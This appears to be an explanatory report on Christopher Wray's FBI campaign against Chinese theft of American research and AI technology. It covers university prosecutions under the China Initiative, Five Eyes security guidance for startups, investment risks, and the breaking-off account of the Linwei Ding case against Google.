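# Christopher Wray's FBI and the protection of American AI research and startups

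## The FBI's campaign in universities, 2017 to 2022

Christopher Wray became the eighth director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) on 2 August 2017, according to PBS Books' *FBI Director Christopher Wray* (2022), and held the post until January 2025. A former prosecutor, he had joined the Justice Department in Georgia in 1997. From 2003 to 2005 he ran its criminal division, where his duties included counterintelligence and export controls, and he then spent more than a decade in private practice. From early 2018 he made China's theft of American technology a main theme of his speeches and testimony, and universities were among the first places he warned about.

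The FBI investigates federal crimes and also handles domestic counterintelligence, which means looking for foreign spies inside the United States. Some countries separate these jobs. In Britain, the security service MI5 does the second and leaves arrests to the police. (The heads of the FBI and MI5 first shared a public platform in July 2022, to warn about China; Politicsweb's *FBI and Mi5's warning of Chinese spying in and against the West* (2022) carries the speech.) When an employee copies a company's designs for a foreign government, the case falls under both jobs, and FBI agents can use intelligence methods, criminal charges or both. By April 2019, economic espionage dominated the bureau's counterintelligence work, Wray said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *A Conversation With Christopher Wray*.

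Congress created the two relevant crimes in the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. Both involve trade secrets, which are information that is valuable because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* provisions set out the elements and prison terms, and the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024) explains the fines.

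| | Theft of trade secrets (section 1832) | Economic espionage (section 1831) |
|---|---|---|
| Intended beneficiary | Anyone other than the owner | A foreign government, or a body or agent of one |
| Kind of benefit | Economic | Economic, reputational, strategic or tactical |
| Harm to the owner | The thief must intend it or know of it | No such requirement |
| Maximum prison term per count | 10 years | 15 years |
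| Maximum fine for an individual per count | $250,000 | $5 million |
| Maximum fine for an organisation | The greater of $5 million or three times the secret's value | The greater of $10 million or three times the secret's value |
| Senior Justice Department approval for charges | Not required | Required |

A court may raise those fines to as much as twice the gain or loss from the crime. Under either section, an attempt or a conspiracy carries the same maximum penalty as a completed theft, and prosecutors need not show that anyone profited.

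The foreign link distinguishes economic espionage cases, and it can be hard to prove. The Congressional Research Service points out that the beneficiary must have a substantial connection to a foreign government, so a company does not qualify merely by being foreign. Wray often said that the line between the state and private business barely exists in China. That may describe Chinese politics accurately, but a prosecutor must prove the connection for the particular beneficiary, as well as what the defendant intended or knew.

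In university cases the difficulty starts earlier, with whether the research is a trade secret at all, because academic scientists publish their work. A chemist who takes published research to China has taken nothing that either section protects. Wray described a campaign of theft, but most of the professors the Justice Department charged in these years were accused of offenses other than theft.

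### Wray's argument

At a Senate hearing in February 2018, Marco Rubio, a Republican senator from Florida, asked Wray about the risk from Chinese students in advanced science and mathematics programmes. Wray answered that almost every FBI field office was seeing "nontraditional collectors" on campuses, his term for people who gather technology for a foreign state without being intelligence officers. He said they included professors and scientists as well as students. He complained of "the level of naïveté on the part of the academic sector", and said the threat came from the whole of Chinese society and would require a response from the whole of American society. Duke University's *What the FBI Director told me universities should do* reproduces the exchange.

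Over the next two years Wray explained his reasoning. In *FBI Director Christopher Wray's Opening Remarks*, a speech of February 2020, he argued that China had grown by combining cheap labour with Western capital and technology, and that its leaders knew this could not last. He quoted the Chinese premier, who had conceded in March 2019 that the country's capacity for innovation was not strong. Wray said China therefore sought foreign technology by every available route, from hacking and corrupt insiders (people with authorised access to what they take) to investments and company purchases that break no law. In his account, Chinese companies take part because Chinese law compels them to give the government information on request, and some graduate students and researchers take part too. He considered American universities good targets because they exist to share what they find, but he did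 not want them to stop sharing it.

Wray's argument drew much of its political force from the fact that public money had funded the research. In July 2020, he said at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, that China pays scientists at American universities to pass on federally funded research, so that "American taxpayers are effectively footing the bill" for China's technological development (transcript in Mead and Wray 2020, *The Threat Posed by the Chinese Government and the Chinese Communist Party*). He added that Chinese firms then use the results to undercut American companies and research institutions, and that Americans lose jobs as a result.

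Wray's examples included corn seeds, wind turbines and a foam for submarines. He mentioned artificial intelligence mainly as a use for stolen data. He said China's development of AI tools was fed by hacks such as the Chinese military's theft of 150 million people's records from Equifax, a credit reporting company. The FBI had roughly a thousand open investigations, a count of suspected cases rather than proven ones.

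### What he asked of universities

In July 2018 Charlie Dunlap of Duke University, which has a campus in China, asked Wray at the Aspen Security Forum what universities should do to protect themselves. Wray said that the main concern was with graduate study and with science and engineering, and he advised universities to talk to their local FBI office. He said the bureau was "not telling them what to do". According to Wray, some universities had heard the facts and pushed back on certain research exchanges of their own accord. He said others should go on collaborating but think carefully about what they were getting into.

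By February 2020, Wray's requests were more specific. He urged universities to protect students from intimidation by foreign governments and give them a way to report it. He also wanted universities to seek transparency and reciprocity in agreements with foreign institutions, and to do "due diligence" on the foreign nationals they allowed to work and study on campus. He asked them to call the FBI if something worried them.

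The FBI conducted its outreach through its Office of Private Sector. Each of the 56 field offices had a private sector coordinator, who briefed local businesses and universities and put them in touch with the right people in the bureau. Nationally, the office dealt with the American Council on Education, the Association of American Universities and the main association of public and land-grant universities. In October 2019 the FBI brought more than 100 people to its headquarters for a summit on academia. Large companies had their own channel, the Domestic Security Alliance Council. The coordinators offered information and advice but no funding. The bureau could also act without the universities' consent. Churchill and Gan, in *China 'determined to steal up economic ladder at US' expense'*, noted in April 2019 that it had reportedly blocked the visas of some Chinese scholars.

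Lee Bollinger, then president of Columbia, objected to the advice. In *No, I Won't Start Spying on My Foreign-Born Students*, Bollinger (2019) wrote that the authorities were encouraging universities to monitor foreign-born students and visiting scholars, particularly ethnically Chinese ones. Officials who visited Columbia had offered little guidance beyond telling it to be vigilant. Bollinger accepted that universities must guard sensitive research and work done with companies, and he admitted that there had been isolated incidents of academics sharing such material with foreign governments. But he thought the monitoring was wrong, and also futile, because a foreign rival can read most campus research in journals and patent filings without sending anyone to America. He proposed more green cards instead, so that foreign graduates could stay and work for American companies.

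Bollinger's objection counts against the request for due diligence, which indicated whom universities should check (foreign nationals) but gave them very little guidance on what to check for. It does not address Wray's other worry, about established scientists who take a foreign government's money and hide it.

### How a talent programme works

That worry centred on talent programmes: schemes, here usually Chinese and state-sponsored, that offer money, posts or laboratories to experts who bring their knowledge to the sponsoring country. The best known was the Thousand Talents Program. (Linwei Ding, the Google engineer whom prosecutors later charged with stealing AI trade secrets, also applied to a talent programme.)

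The process begins when a candidate applies or a Chinese institution approaches them. Applicants may say what knowledge they will bring. Shan Shi, a scientist in Texas, pledged to "digest" and "absorb" American technology for the submarine foam. The sponsor offers a package that can include a title, a salary, living expenses and the cost of a new laboratory. The recruit then takes up the foreign post. In the cases that most troubled the FBI, the recruit also keeps the American post and so owes work and candour to both employers. The recruit brings the knowledge to a Chinese laboratory or company.

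Joining a talent recruitment program is not in itself a crime. Wray told the Council on Foreign Relations in 2019 that "talent recruitment in the academic sector is fine", though it could be abused. An employer may forbid its staff to join, but a breach of that rule is for the employer to handle. The US Department of Energy moved in June 2019 to keep its scientists out of Thousand Talents, the Taipei Times reported.

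Recruits commit a crime when they steal, break export controls or lie. Hongjin Tan, who had applied to Thousand Talents, went to prison for stealing trade secrets that Wray valued at more than $1 billion from a petroleum company in Oklahoma. Shi also went to prison. Xiao-Jiang Li, a former professor at Emory University, pleaded guilty only to filing a false tax return that left out his Thousand Talents income, which Wray put at a total of half a million dollars. Song Guo Zheng, a professor at Ohio State University, admitted hiding his part in Chinese talent recruitment so that he could use millions of dollars in American grants, and was sentenced to three years in prison, according to USAGM.

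A scientist who fails to disclose a talent contract to a federal agency commits a crime only if the scientist knowingly made a false statement and the falsehood was material, meaning that it could have influenced the agency's decision.

At the Hudson Institute, a viewer asked Wray what share of the cases against researchers involved the transfer of significant research and what share were procedural. He gave no figure. He said the FBI used whatever charges were "the most readily provable" and sometimes chose a charge to protect its sources and methods. He also defended concealment charges in their own right, because a university that does not know about a foreign contract cannot make an informed decision about it. That is a good reason to punish a deliberate lie, but a concealment charge is poor evidence of theft. Outsiders cannot tell whether the FBI held back secret proof of theft in a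 given case or had none.

### The China Initiative in court

The Justice Department launched the China Initiative on 1 November 2018 (Kwok, 2022, *DOJ Steps Back From China Initiative but Remains Focused on China-Related Enforcement*). The programme prioritised prosecuting economic espionage and related offences linked to China. It also included outreach to businesses and research institutions (Heritage Foundation, 2022), so Wray's briefings and the department's prosecutions were now part of the same effort.

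Ambrose (2022) wrote in *Discarding 'China Initiative' Label, DOJ Pledges Prosecutorial Restraint on Research Security* that many of the China Initiative's cases were uncontroversial. The academic cases caused an outcry because few alleged theft or espionage. Prosecutors instead accused researchers of defrauding their funding agencies by not disclosing ties to Chinese institutions.

The case of Charles Lieber, who chaired Harvard's chemistry department, is about the strongest support for that argument. Prosecutors charged him in January 2020, and within days Wray cited the case as one of three that the Boston field office alone had investigated in about a month. According to the government, Lieber held a post as "strategic scientist" at a university in Wuhan and received $50,000 a month, more than $150,000 in living expenses and more than $1.5 million to set up a laboratory there. He allegedly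 hid all this from Harvard and from the National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of medical research. He was convicted in December 2021. The Michigan Star's *DOJ Kills the China Initiative, Kowtowing to a Chinese-American Group*, a hostile account of the programme's closure, cited the conviction alongside eight other cases that the Justice Department counted as successes that year. Nobody could mistake an arrangement of that size for a paperwork error, but the indictment that Wray described was for false statements, and a guilty verdict on that charge does not establish that any secret went to China.

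Gang Chen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), faced a similar accusation. In January 2021, prosecutors charged him with failing to disclose ties to Chinese institutions in a 2017 grant application to the Department of Energy. A year later they dropped the case "in the interests of justice", after a statement by an Energy Department official undercut it. Chen maintained that the department had never expected him to list the activities, and that prosecutors had neither obtained nor turned over the evidence of this. He also blamed the department for not speaking up sooner. If his account is right, the omissions could hardly have misled the department, and prosecutors could have learned this before charging him by asking the department what its form required.

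That same month, Wray said in a speech at the Reagan Library in California that the threat from China was more brazen and more damaging than ever. He mentioned the FBI's work to protect academic research but, as Federal Times' *FBI chief* noted, did not discuss the China Initiative.

Matthew Olsen, the new head of the Justice Department's National Security Division, ended the programme on 23 February 2022. Olsen (2022) said in *Countering Nation-State Threats* that by grouping cases under a China label, the department had helped to create a "harmful perception" that it applied a lower standard to conduct linked to China, or viewed people with family or ethnic ties to the country differently. Scientists had told him that the grant fraud cases were chilling research. He argued that the loss of trust was also a security problem, because it alienated the communities that the Chinese government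 targets. He wanted a framework that also covered Russia, Iran and North Korea. He believed that genuine security concerns had driven the cases, and did not concede that they had been biased. He quoted Wray's Reagan Library warning with approval.

The new practice matters more than the change of name. Olsen's division would supervise academic cases directly. It would weigh the evidence of intent and materiality, and the connection to national or economic security, before choosing between prosecution and a civil or administrative remedy. If a researcher voluntarily corrected an omission and settled the matter with the agency, that would count against bringing charges. Chen's prosecution would have had trouble passing this test. However, Olsen let the pending cases continue and said he was comfortable with them.

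Republican senators protested. In a letter to Olsen, Grassley (2022) pointed out that 80 percent of the department's economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state. That is a fair reason to concentrate on China in espionage cases, but it has little bearing on the grant disclosure cases, where Olsen had made his main change.

### The profiling objection and Wray's reply

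Critics had accused the FBI of ethnic profiling before the China Initiative began. After Wray's testimony of February 2018, 14 Asian American organisations wrote to him requesting a meeting and warning of bias and wrongful prosecution. HuffPost's *FBI Director Defends Remarks That Chinese People In U.S. Pose Threats* recounts the dispute and its history. In 2015 FBI agents arrested Xiaoxing Xi, a physicist at Temple University, on charges of sharing technology with China, and held his family at gunpoint. Prosecutors dropped the charges within months. The case against Sherry Chen, a hydrologist, collapsed the same year, a week before her trial. Wray was still in private practice at the time, so critics could argue that the problem went beyond any one director or programme.

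The Committee of 100, a Chinese American organisation, found that Asian defendants were more likely than any other group to face economic espionage charges, that they turned out to be innocent twice as often, and that those convicted received sentences twice as long. The first finding does not show whether investigators treated Asian defendants unfairly, because one would also expect it if Wray was right about where the thefts came from. The second is harder to explain that way, because cases against one group should not fail at twice the rate if investigators applied the same standard of evidence to everybody.

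Critics also objected to what the FBI considered suspicious. AsAmNews' *FBI director defends investigations of Chinese professors* reports that Ann Lin, who directs the University of Michigan's centre for Chinese studies, raised this with Wray when he spoke there in December 2022. She said critics believed that the bureau presumed routine contact with colleagues in China to be evidence of a crime, and mistook university-sponsored grants and collaborations for personal payments to scientists. The two complaints are stronger together. Many active scientists have foreign collaborators, and disclosure forms are easy to fill in imperfectly. Investigators who look hardest at ties to China will therefore find errors mostly among people with such ties, many of them of Chinese descent, even if no agent is prejudiced and no theft lies behind the errors.

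Wray had given his main reply in 2018, when he told NBC News that the FBI did not open investigations because of race, ethnicity or national origin, but that its economic espionage investigations kept leading back to China. He said repeatedly in speeches that the threat was the Chinese government and the Communist Party, and that it was "not about the Chinese people". In July 2020 he added that the United States welcomed more than 100,000 Chinese students and researchers a year and was better for the contributions of people like them.

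In Michigan he defended the investigations outright. Lin reminded him that juries had acquitted several Chinese scientists and that judges had thrown out many of the charges. "We base our cases on the facts and the law," Wray answered, according to The Michigan Daily's *FBI Director Christopher Wray speaks at Ford School*, adding that some cases succeed and some do not. He said China was waging an "international talent war" and the FBI had a duty to help universities protect their research. He described Chinese Americans as being on the FBI's side and as targets of the Chinese government. That last remark had some support, since the Justice Department had by then charged nine people over Operation Fox Hunt, a Chinese government campaign that used threats against relatives, among other methods, to force people living in the United States to return to China.

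This assurance is a clear answer to the accusation that agents picked their targets by race, though listeners have to take the FBI's word for it. It does not address the failed cases. An investigation can start from an honest suspicion and still end in charges over a disclosure that nobody had required, whatever a director says about motives. By December 2022, the safeguard against that was Olsen's instruction to consider intent and materiality before charging anyone.

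## Warnings to AI companies and their investors, 2023 and 2024

Wray gave artificial intelligence a larger place in his warnings within weeks of his visit to Michigan. On 19 January 2023, he told a panel at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Switzerland, that he was "deeply concerned" about the Chinese government's AI programme. According to *FBI chief is ‘deeply concerned’ by China’s A.I. program* (Tucker, 2023), Wray said Beijing had built its AI ambitions on intellectual property and sensitive data stolen over many years, and could use better AI to hack more, steal more and repress dissidents at home and abroad. The Chinese embassy did not immediately respond, but Beijing has repeatedly accused Washington of fearmongering.

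Much of this extended Wray's 2020 claim about the Equifax hack, that China had the data and AI would help exploit it. Over the following year, he and his officials put more emphasis on another claim, that China was trying to steal American AI itself. That claim needs separate evidence, because the theft of millions of credit records shows that Chinese hackers can take data in bulk, not that anyone has taken an AI model or the methods for training one.

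Wray spoke again about stolen data at a cybersecurity summit in Atlanta on 26 July 2023. Two days later, senior FBI officials held a call with reporters about the theft of AI technology. According to CyberScoop's *FBI warns of broad AI threats facing tech companies and the public*, they expected foreign governments, above all China's, to target algorithms, data expertise and computing infrastructure in companies, universities and government laboratories. They expected these governments to target people too, and one official called American talent "one of the most desirable aspects in the AI supply chain". The methods ranged from hacking to lucrative job offers and commercial investment, and some were legal.

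The bureau put so much effort into warnings partly because some ways of acquiring a company's technology are legal. FBI agents cannot arrest an engineer for accepting a better salary in Beijing or penalize a fund for legally buying shares, so in these cases they can only persuade the company to be careful.

The officials said no recent event had prompted the call. According to The Standard's *FBI warns about China theft of US AI technology* (2023), they also said that most of the FBI's AI cases so far involved criminals who used the technology for traditional schemes. This suggests that AI theft was still a small part of the bureau's work. China denied the allegations. In September, Wray told a conference in Washington that hostile governments were already exploiting AI, but he gave no specifics, according to VOA's *FBI Echoes Warning on Danger of Artificial Intelligence*.

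### The Palo Alto summit

In October 2023 Wray continued his campaign in Silicon Valley by inviting his counterparts from the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, to a summit on emerging technology in Palo Alto. The guests were Mike Burgess of Australia, David Vigneault of Canada, Andrew Hampton of New Zealand and Ken McCallum of Britain's MI5. On 17 October the five men appeared together at the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, where its director, former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, questioned them. More than 450 people attended, according to The Stanford Daily's *‘Unprecedented response to unprecedented threat’* (2023).

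The five chiefs met often, but they had never appeared in public together. In the transcript published by the Hoover Institution (2023), Wray said they were doing so now to show how seriously they took the Chinese government's threat to innovation, and to work more closely with private companies. McCallum gave a more practical reason. MI5 had once protected government secrets, infrastructure and a few large companies, but the technology that now needed protection was also in university laboratories and promising startups. Their staff might never have thought that national security concerned them, and no security service could brief them all privately.

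Burgess accepted that all countries spy but objected to the scale of China's effort, which he called the most sustained and sophisticated theft of intellectual property and expertise in history. McCallum spoke of a "sharp rise" in attempts by other states to steal competitive advantage, though he did not name them, according to The Record's *Five Eyes intelligence chiefs warn of ‘sharp rise’ in commercial espionage* (2023). A Chinese embassy spokesman, Liu Pengyu, rejected "groundless allegations and smears" and said China was committed to protecting intellectual property, The Washington Times (2023) reported.

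Wray listed AI first among the technologies China wanted. He said AI was already turning "junior varsity" attackers into competent ones and would soon make the best attackers more dangerous. He said the FBI was also worried about the theft of AI, because America led the world in the field. He linked the two dangers, saying China could apply stolen AI to the personal and corporate data it had already stolen, and so improve a hacking programme he described as bigger than those of all other major nations combined.

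Nobody on the panel described a case of an AI company losing its technology. This was a missed opportunity, because Vigneault told the audience that it was "not enough to cry wolf" and that concrete examples persuade people. He had once shown an unsuspecting Canadian business leader that the firm's components had ended up in Russian drones used in Ukraine. Wray could have cited the case of Xiaolang Zhang, a former Apple employee whom federal agents stopped at San Jose airport in July 2018 as he was about to fly to Beijing. Zhang later pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets from Apple's autonomous-driving programme.

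Wray was more persuasive about why startups were vulnerable. He said that at some point between "four guys in a garage" and a thriving business, a company's technology becomes good enough to interest China, but its security is still no better than when it started. He wanted the FBI to reach such companies early, and to reach the venture capital firms that fund them.

### The five principles

The five agencies used the summit to publish a short set of principles for technology companies. NZSIS's *Five Principles to Secure Innovation*, from the New Zealand Security Intelligence Service, gives the text. The principles apply to any technology, so an AI company has to work out what they mean for its own business. Suppose that ten people are training their own language model. Their most valuable assets are probably the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), the training code and the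 data they have prepared. They might follow the principles in this way:

1. Know the threats. The agencies list seven routes to a company's technology: insiders, hacking, physical access, foreign travel, investment, foreign laws and suppliers. The founders would consider how somebody could reach the weights by each route, for example through a departing engineer or the cloud provider that stores them.
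2. Secure your business environment. One person on the board, probably a founder, takes charge of security. The company limits access to the weights to the few people who need it, records who downloads them, and decides in advance what to do if a copy goes missing.
3. Secure your products. The company builds in security from the start. It might let customers use the model over the internet while keeping the weights on its own servers. It also decides what to patent, what to publish and what to keep secret, and writes this into employment contracts.
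4. Secure your partnerships. The founders find out who their suppliers, collaborators and investors are and who owns them. They share only what each one needs. A prospective customer can test the model without seeing the training code.
5. Secure your growth. Before the company opens an office abroad, it checks export controls and whether local law could force it to hand over data. Staff travel with laptops that hold nothing sensitive. New recruits go through screening and security training.

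Most of this advice is ordinary good practice that would also help against criminals and commercial rivals. A founder can follow it without accepting everything that Wray and Burgess said about China. A company with access limits and download records can also show a court that it took the reasonable steps that trade secret law requires.

There is little evidence of how well such advice works. McCallum told the summit that 84 percent of the universities that had received similar British guidance had changed how they made decisions. That figure comes from a survey about procedures and does not measure how many thefts the universities prevented.

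### What Wray wanted from AI companies

On 9 January 2024 Wray spoke to chief executives at a roundtable that CNBC (2024) held with him and General Paul Nakasone, the head of the National Security Agency (NSA). Wray said that most discussion of AI concerned how criminals might use it and how defenders might respond. He wanted more focus on protecting American AI research. He thought that 18 of the world's 20 most successful AI companies were American, and he was sure that foreign adversaries, especially the Chinese, were targeting them.

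Wray did not say who had ranked the companies or how. His number, if correct, shows why China would want American AI but doesn't measure how often anyone has tried to take it. Nakasone also concluded that America had the lead, but his evidence was that its adversaries were using American AI. The NSA had set up an Artificial Intelligence Security Center to help companies understand how foreign spies might steal from them.

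Above all, Wray wanted companies and the FBI to exchange information. The bureau would tell companies what it knew about threats so they could strengthen their networks. He said private companies held most of the country's innovation, and that the FBI could not solve the problem through investigations alone. China's hackers would outnumber the bureau 50 to one even if it ignored every other adversary. In Palo Alto he had said that some of the more sophisticated companies already joined the FBI in operations to disrupt attackers, and that companies were bringing the bureau their own ideas.

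Wray's chief of staff, Jonathan Lenzner, gave chief executives more specific advice in August 2024. He said in Washington AI Network's *Exclusive Interview live from FBI Headquarters Featuring Jonathan Lenzner and Bryan Vorndran* (2024) that they should get to know their local field office and the headquarters divisions that cover their industry "before the attack happens". *NY Tech Week 2025* (2025), from Fenwick, a law firm that advises startups, describes such relationships as an exchange in which companies get government intelligence and the FBI gets a view of emerging technology.

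At the roundtable Wray also argued for renewing Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which allows American agencies to collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. He said the FBI relied on it more than any other tool to learn which businesses hackers had targeted, and that the victims often did not know until agents warned them. Privacy groups objected that the agencies also collected Americans' communications and searched them improperly. Wray admitted past failures to follow the rules but said compliance had reached 98 or 99 percent. Such warnings help a small company, which is unlikely to detect a foreign intelligence service by itself, but they depend on a surveillance power that some of its customers may distrust.

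### How an investment can expose a company's technology

Wray had been warning about lawful Chinese investment since 2020, and in Palo Alto he spoke of "seemingly innocuous" joint ventures and investments that gave China a way into companies. In July 2024, other agencies explained how such investments work in a bulletin titled *Protecting U.S. Emerging Technology Companies from Investment by Foreign Threat Actors*. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, published it.

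A startup usually pays for staff and computing by selling shares, often to a venture capital fund. Limited partners supply most of the fund's money and normally let its managers choose which companies to invest in.

A startup can lose its technology secrets before anybody invests. In due diligence, investors examine a company's finances, legal position and technology before they buy. An AI startup might show them its training methods to prove that its model is as good as it claims. An investor who wanted only the information can then walk away. According to ODNI, some American and European firms have accused investors based in China of doing this. ODNI also describes a British firm that agreed to a takeover by an investor in China and began to transfer technology in return for part of the price. The investor later abandoned the purchase, which left the firm facing bankruptcy.

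If the investor does buy, even a small stake can bring access. An investor with a 5 percent stake cannot outvote the founders, but the investment contract may include a board seat or a right to regular technical reports. The investor then learns what the company is building and how well it works, and can press the founders to choose a particular partner or supplier. ODNI warns that foreign investors may structure such deals to avoid scrutiny by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), the government body that reviews certain investments for national security risks.

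The founders may not know that they have taken a foreign state's money. A state body can fund an offshore company that becomes a limited partner in an American venture fund, which then buys shares in the startup. The founders deal only with the American fund. The investment gives the state access to technology only if information travels back along the same chain, so founders need to know who the fund's limited partners are and what they are entitled to see. ODNI accepts that some limited partners are truly passive, while others gain influence or access to proprietary data.

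An investor can also bypass the company and pay its employees. In 2023 the chief executive of an American startup, which was suing defendants in China for trade secret theft, told Congress that some Chinese venture firms did this and then funded competitors in China. (Linwei Ding, the Google engineer, also dealt with investors in China.)

Each of these methods is plausible, but the bulletin provides only modest evidence of how common they are. Its examples are mainly complaints from unnamed companies, so outsiders cannot tell whether a government was behind an investor or the investor changed its mind. ODNI also concedes that some of the warning signs, which include complex ownership and the use of intermediaries, may be routine and legal.

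The National Counterintelligence and Security Center issued the bulletin with the investigative services of the Air Force and the Navy and another ODNI office that deals with economic security, according to ODNI's *NCSC and Partners Warn U.S. Emerging Technology Startups About Investment* (2024). The FBI did not issue it and appears in it only as a contact for companies that believe someone has targeted their staff or data. Tips about suspicious investments go to CFIUS.

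The bureau's part in the later Five Eyes guidance was also indirect. On 28 October 2024 the partners launched Secure Innovation, a collection of advice for startups and their investors. ODNI's *Five Eyes Launch Shared Security Advice Campaign for Tech Startups* (2024) presented it as a successor to the Palo Alto summit. British agencies had set up the original campaign, according to Computer Weekly's *UK launches cyber guidance package for tech startups*. The FBI had convened the summit and helped to launch the principles the guidance built on, but the National Counterintelligence and Security Center published the American edition, which does not list the FBI as an author.

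The advice for investors may do more good than the advice for founders, because a founder with no time for security is likely to make time if funding depends on it. ODNI's *Secure Innovation* suggests that venture investors ask who else has put money into a startup, where that money came from, and whether the board discusses security. It also suggests that they write security requirements into the funding agreement.

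### Capital, staff and the priority given to chips

Following the advice can cost a startup investment it needs. ODNI calls foreign private investment potentially "vital" to American startups, and Hampton listed "our need for investment" among the things that hostile actors exploit, in NZSIS's *Five Eyes summit promotes secure innovation* (2023). A founder with several offers can turn down a fund that will not identify its backers, but one with a single offer and two months of cash may have to choose between that fund and closure. ODNI warns that foreign investors prey on struggling firms, but its guidance covers how to check an investor, not where to find other money.

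The agencies acknowledged in their October 2024 guidance that small companies cannot protect everything against every threat, as MeriTalk noted. McCallum said in Palo Alto that it would be "a false victory" to make the average startup as hard a target as MI5 should be.

Hiring raises a similar problem. Vigneault wanted universities and research centres to keep attracting talent from everywhere, including China. But he also told the Palo Alto audience that Chinese law forces any person of Chinese origin, anywhere in the world, to support China's intelligence services. ODNI says, more cautiously, that the law allows those services to compel individuals and organisations to cooperate. An employer who took Vigneault literally would treat every engineer of Chinese descent as a potential spy. At the same event, Wray repeated his usual assurance that the threat was not the Chinese people.

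ODNI's screening advice does not solve the problem that an employer can easily find out where someone comes from but not what they intend to do. The suggested checks on recruits include nationality and immigration status along with criminal and financial records. The advice lists debt, conflicts at work and declining performance among the possible signs of a disgruntled insider, but these are common among people who never steal anything. Universities had faced the same problem when Wray asked them for due diligence on foreign nationals.

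A December 2023 Wall Street Journal article, which To Vima reprints as *China Is Stealing AI Secrets to Turbocharge Spying, U.S. Says*, describes a false alarm at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. OpenAI did what Wray asked of companies and contacted the FBI after forensic work on a laptop led it to suspect that a former employee had taken its secrets to China. The former employee later turned out to be innocent, according to a person familiar with the matter. A ten-person startup would have less evidence for judging whether such a suspicion was right.

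The Journal also reported that the FBI's interest in protecting American AI had in recent years centred more on the makers of advanced chips than on AI companies. Several former American officials said this was because a stolen algorithm could be obsolete within six months. The Journal did not attribute this reasoning to the FBI.

Federal prosecutors had already taken an interest in one chip industry dispute. In 2022 Applied Materials, a supplier of chipmaking technology, sued its rival Mattson Technology, alleging that a former engineer had stolen trade secrets before joining Mattson. An investment arm of the city of Beijing had bought Mattson, a California company, in 2016 and still owned about 45 percent. Prosecutors had filed no charges by December 2023, and Mattson said there was no evidence that it had used any of Applied's information. If the allegation was true, Applied could not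 have prevented the theft by checking its own investors, because the Chinese investor had bought its competitor.

Six months matters a great deal when the leader is only months ahead, though the former officials had a point about AI systems. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article written after the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek, cites estimates that Chinese AI was 7 to 10 months behind. A rival that stole the best American model would catch up at once. Even if it then made no progress for six months, it would still be slightly closer to the leader than before the theft. The article's concern about unreleased models is therefore well founded, because their whole useful life is ahead of them. Stolen training methods may stay useful even longer, since engineers can apply them to the next model.

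Wray could reasonably warn AI companies while his investigators concentrated on chips, because a warning takes little effort and chips are essential to AI. But a startup that took his advice and called the FBI could not be sure how much attention it would get. The bureau has since focused on models as well. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the FBI joined two other agencies in accusing six Chinese companies of distilling American models, which means training their own models on the outputs of stronger ones. Vetting investors and employees offers little protection against distillation, because the copier needs only the model's outputs.

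## The case against Linwei Ding, 2024 to 2026

Wray warned of AI theft during an October 2023 appearance in Palo Alto. By then, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, had copied more than a thousand of the company's confidential files to a personal account, and Google had not noticed. The FBI searched his home less than three months after Wray's warning. The Wire China counts the indictment that followed among the most prominent China-related cases of the Biden administration. The Justice Department's earlier prosecutions of academics over disclosure forms had run into trouble, but this case alleged outright theft from a leading AI company.

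### A second career in China

Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google in May 2019 after working at two American chip design firms. He wrote software that helped graphics processing units (GPUs), chips widely used to train AI models, run efficiently in Google's data centres. From August 2020 he talked to a recruiter in China, who put him in touch with six companies, but little came of it. One thought he lacked experience with GPUs. Another worried that Google relied so heavily on its own systems that its engineers might struggle elsewhere.

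The recruiter then introduced him to Yuan Ye, chairman of the startup Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology, who wanted a chief technology officer. They spoke in May 2022, and on 21 May Ding began uploading Google's files. According to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), he copied text from internal documents into the Apple Notes application on his company laptop, converted the notes into PDF files and uploaded these to his personal Google Cloud account. He continued until 2 May 2023.

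In June 2022 Rongshu offered Ding the job at 100,000 yuan a month (about $14,800), plus a bonus and shares. He stayed in China from late October 2022 to late March 2023 and helped the startup look for investors. He never told Google about the offer or this work. According to The Wire China, Yuan had asked him in August 2022 to brief Rongshu's engineers on Google's internal document library, and had also asked whether any confidentiality rules applied. Ding replied that the rules covered the documents but not what a person knew after leaving the job. That reply makes it hard to believe that Ding thought he could keep the documents, even though engineers may take their general skills to a new employer.

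By spring 2023 the two men were seeking money for a project they called Zhisuan, or "smart computing". Three well-known venture firms declined, one because it wanted more detail on how the system would work. Ding resigned from Rongshu in late April. By 30 May he was acting as chief executive of his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which he incorporated in October. The company proposed to build software for managing large groups of AI chips.

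Zhisuan's investor was MiraclePlus, a Chinese startup programme that normally invests $300,000 in each company it accepts for 7 percent of the shares. Prosecutors alleged that Ding lied to get in. They said he named a Google vice president he had never met as a reference, created a Gmail account in that person's name and downloaded a voice-changing program the day before a scheduled reference call. It is unclear whether the call took place. They also said a product video he submitted showed Google's technology.

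On 24 November 2023, while still a Google employee, Ding pitched Zhisuan to investors at a MiraclePlus event in Beijing. A slide in his pitch described him as one of fewer than ten people in the world who could build a computing platform with tens of thousands of chips. Five days later he sent a Zhisuan chat group a document that said of Google's platform, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

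### How Google missed the uploads

Google had far more security than the startups Wray worried about. It logged employees' file transfers, ran a system to detect data leaving its network, and limited access from China. It also alerted its security team if somebody used an employee's account in one place while the employee's badge opened a door in another.

Prosecutors said that copying the text into Apple Notes helped Ding avoid immediate detection, but they did not explain exactly why. Pasting text into a new document probably breaks its link to the original file, so monitoring software is less likely to match it to the original.

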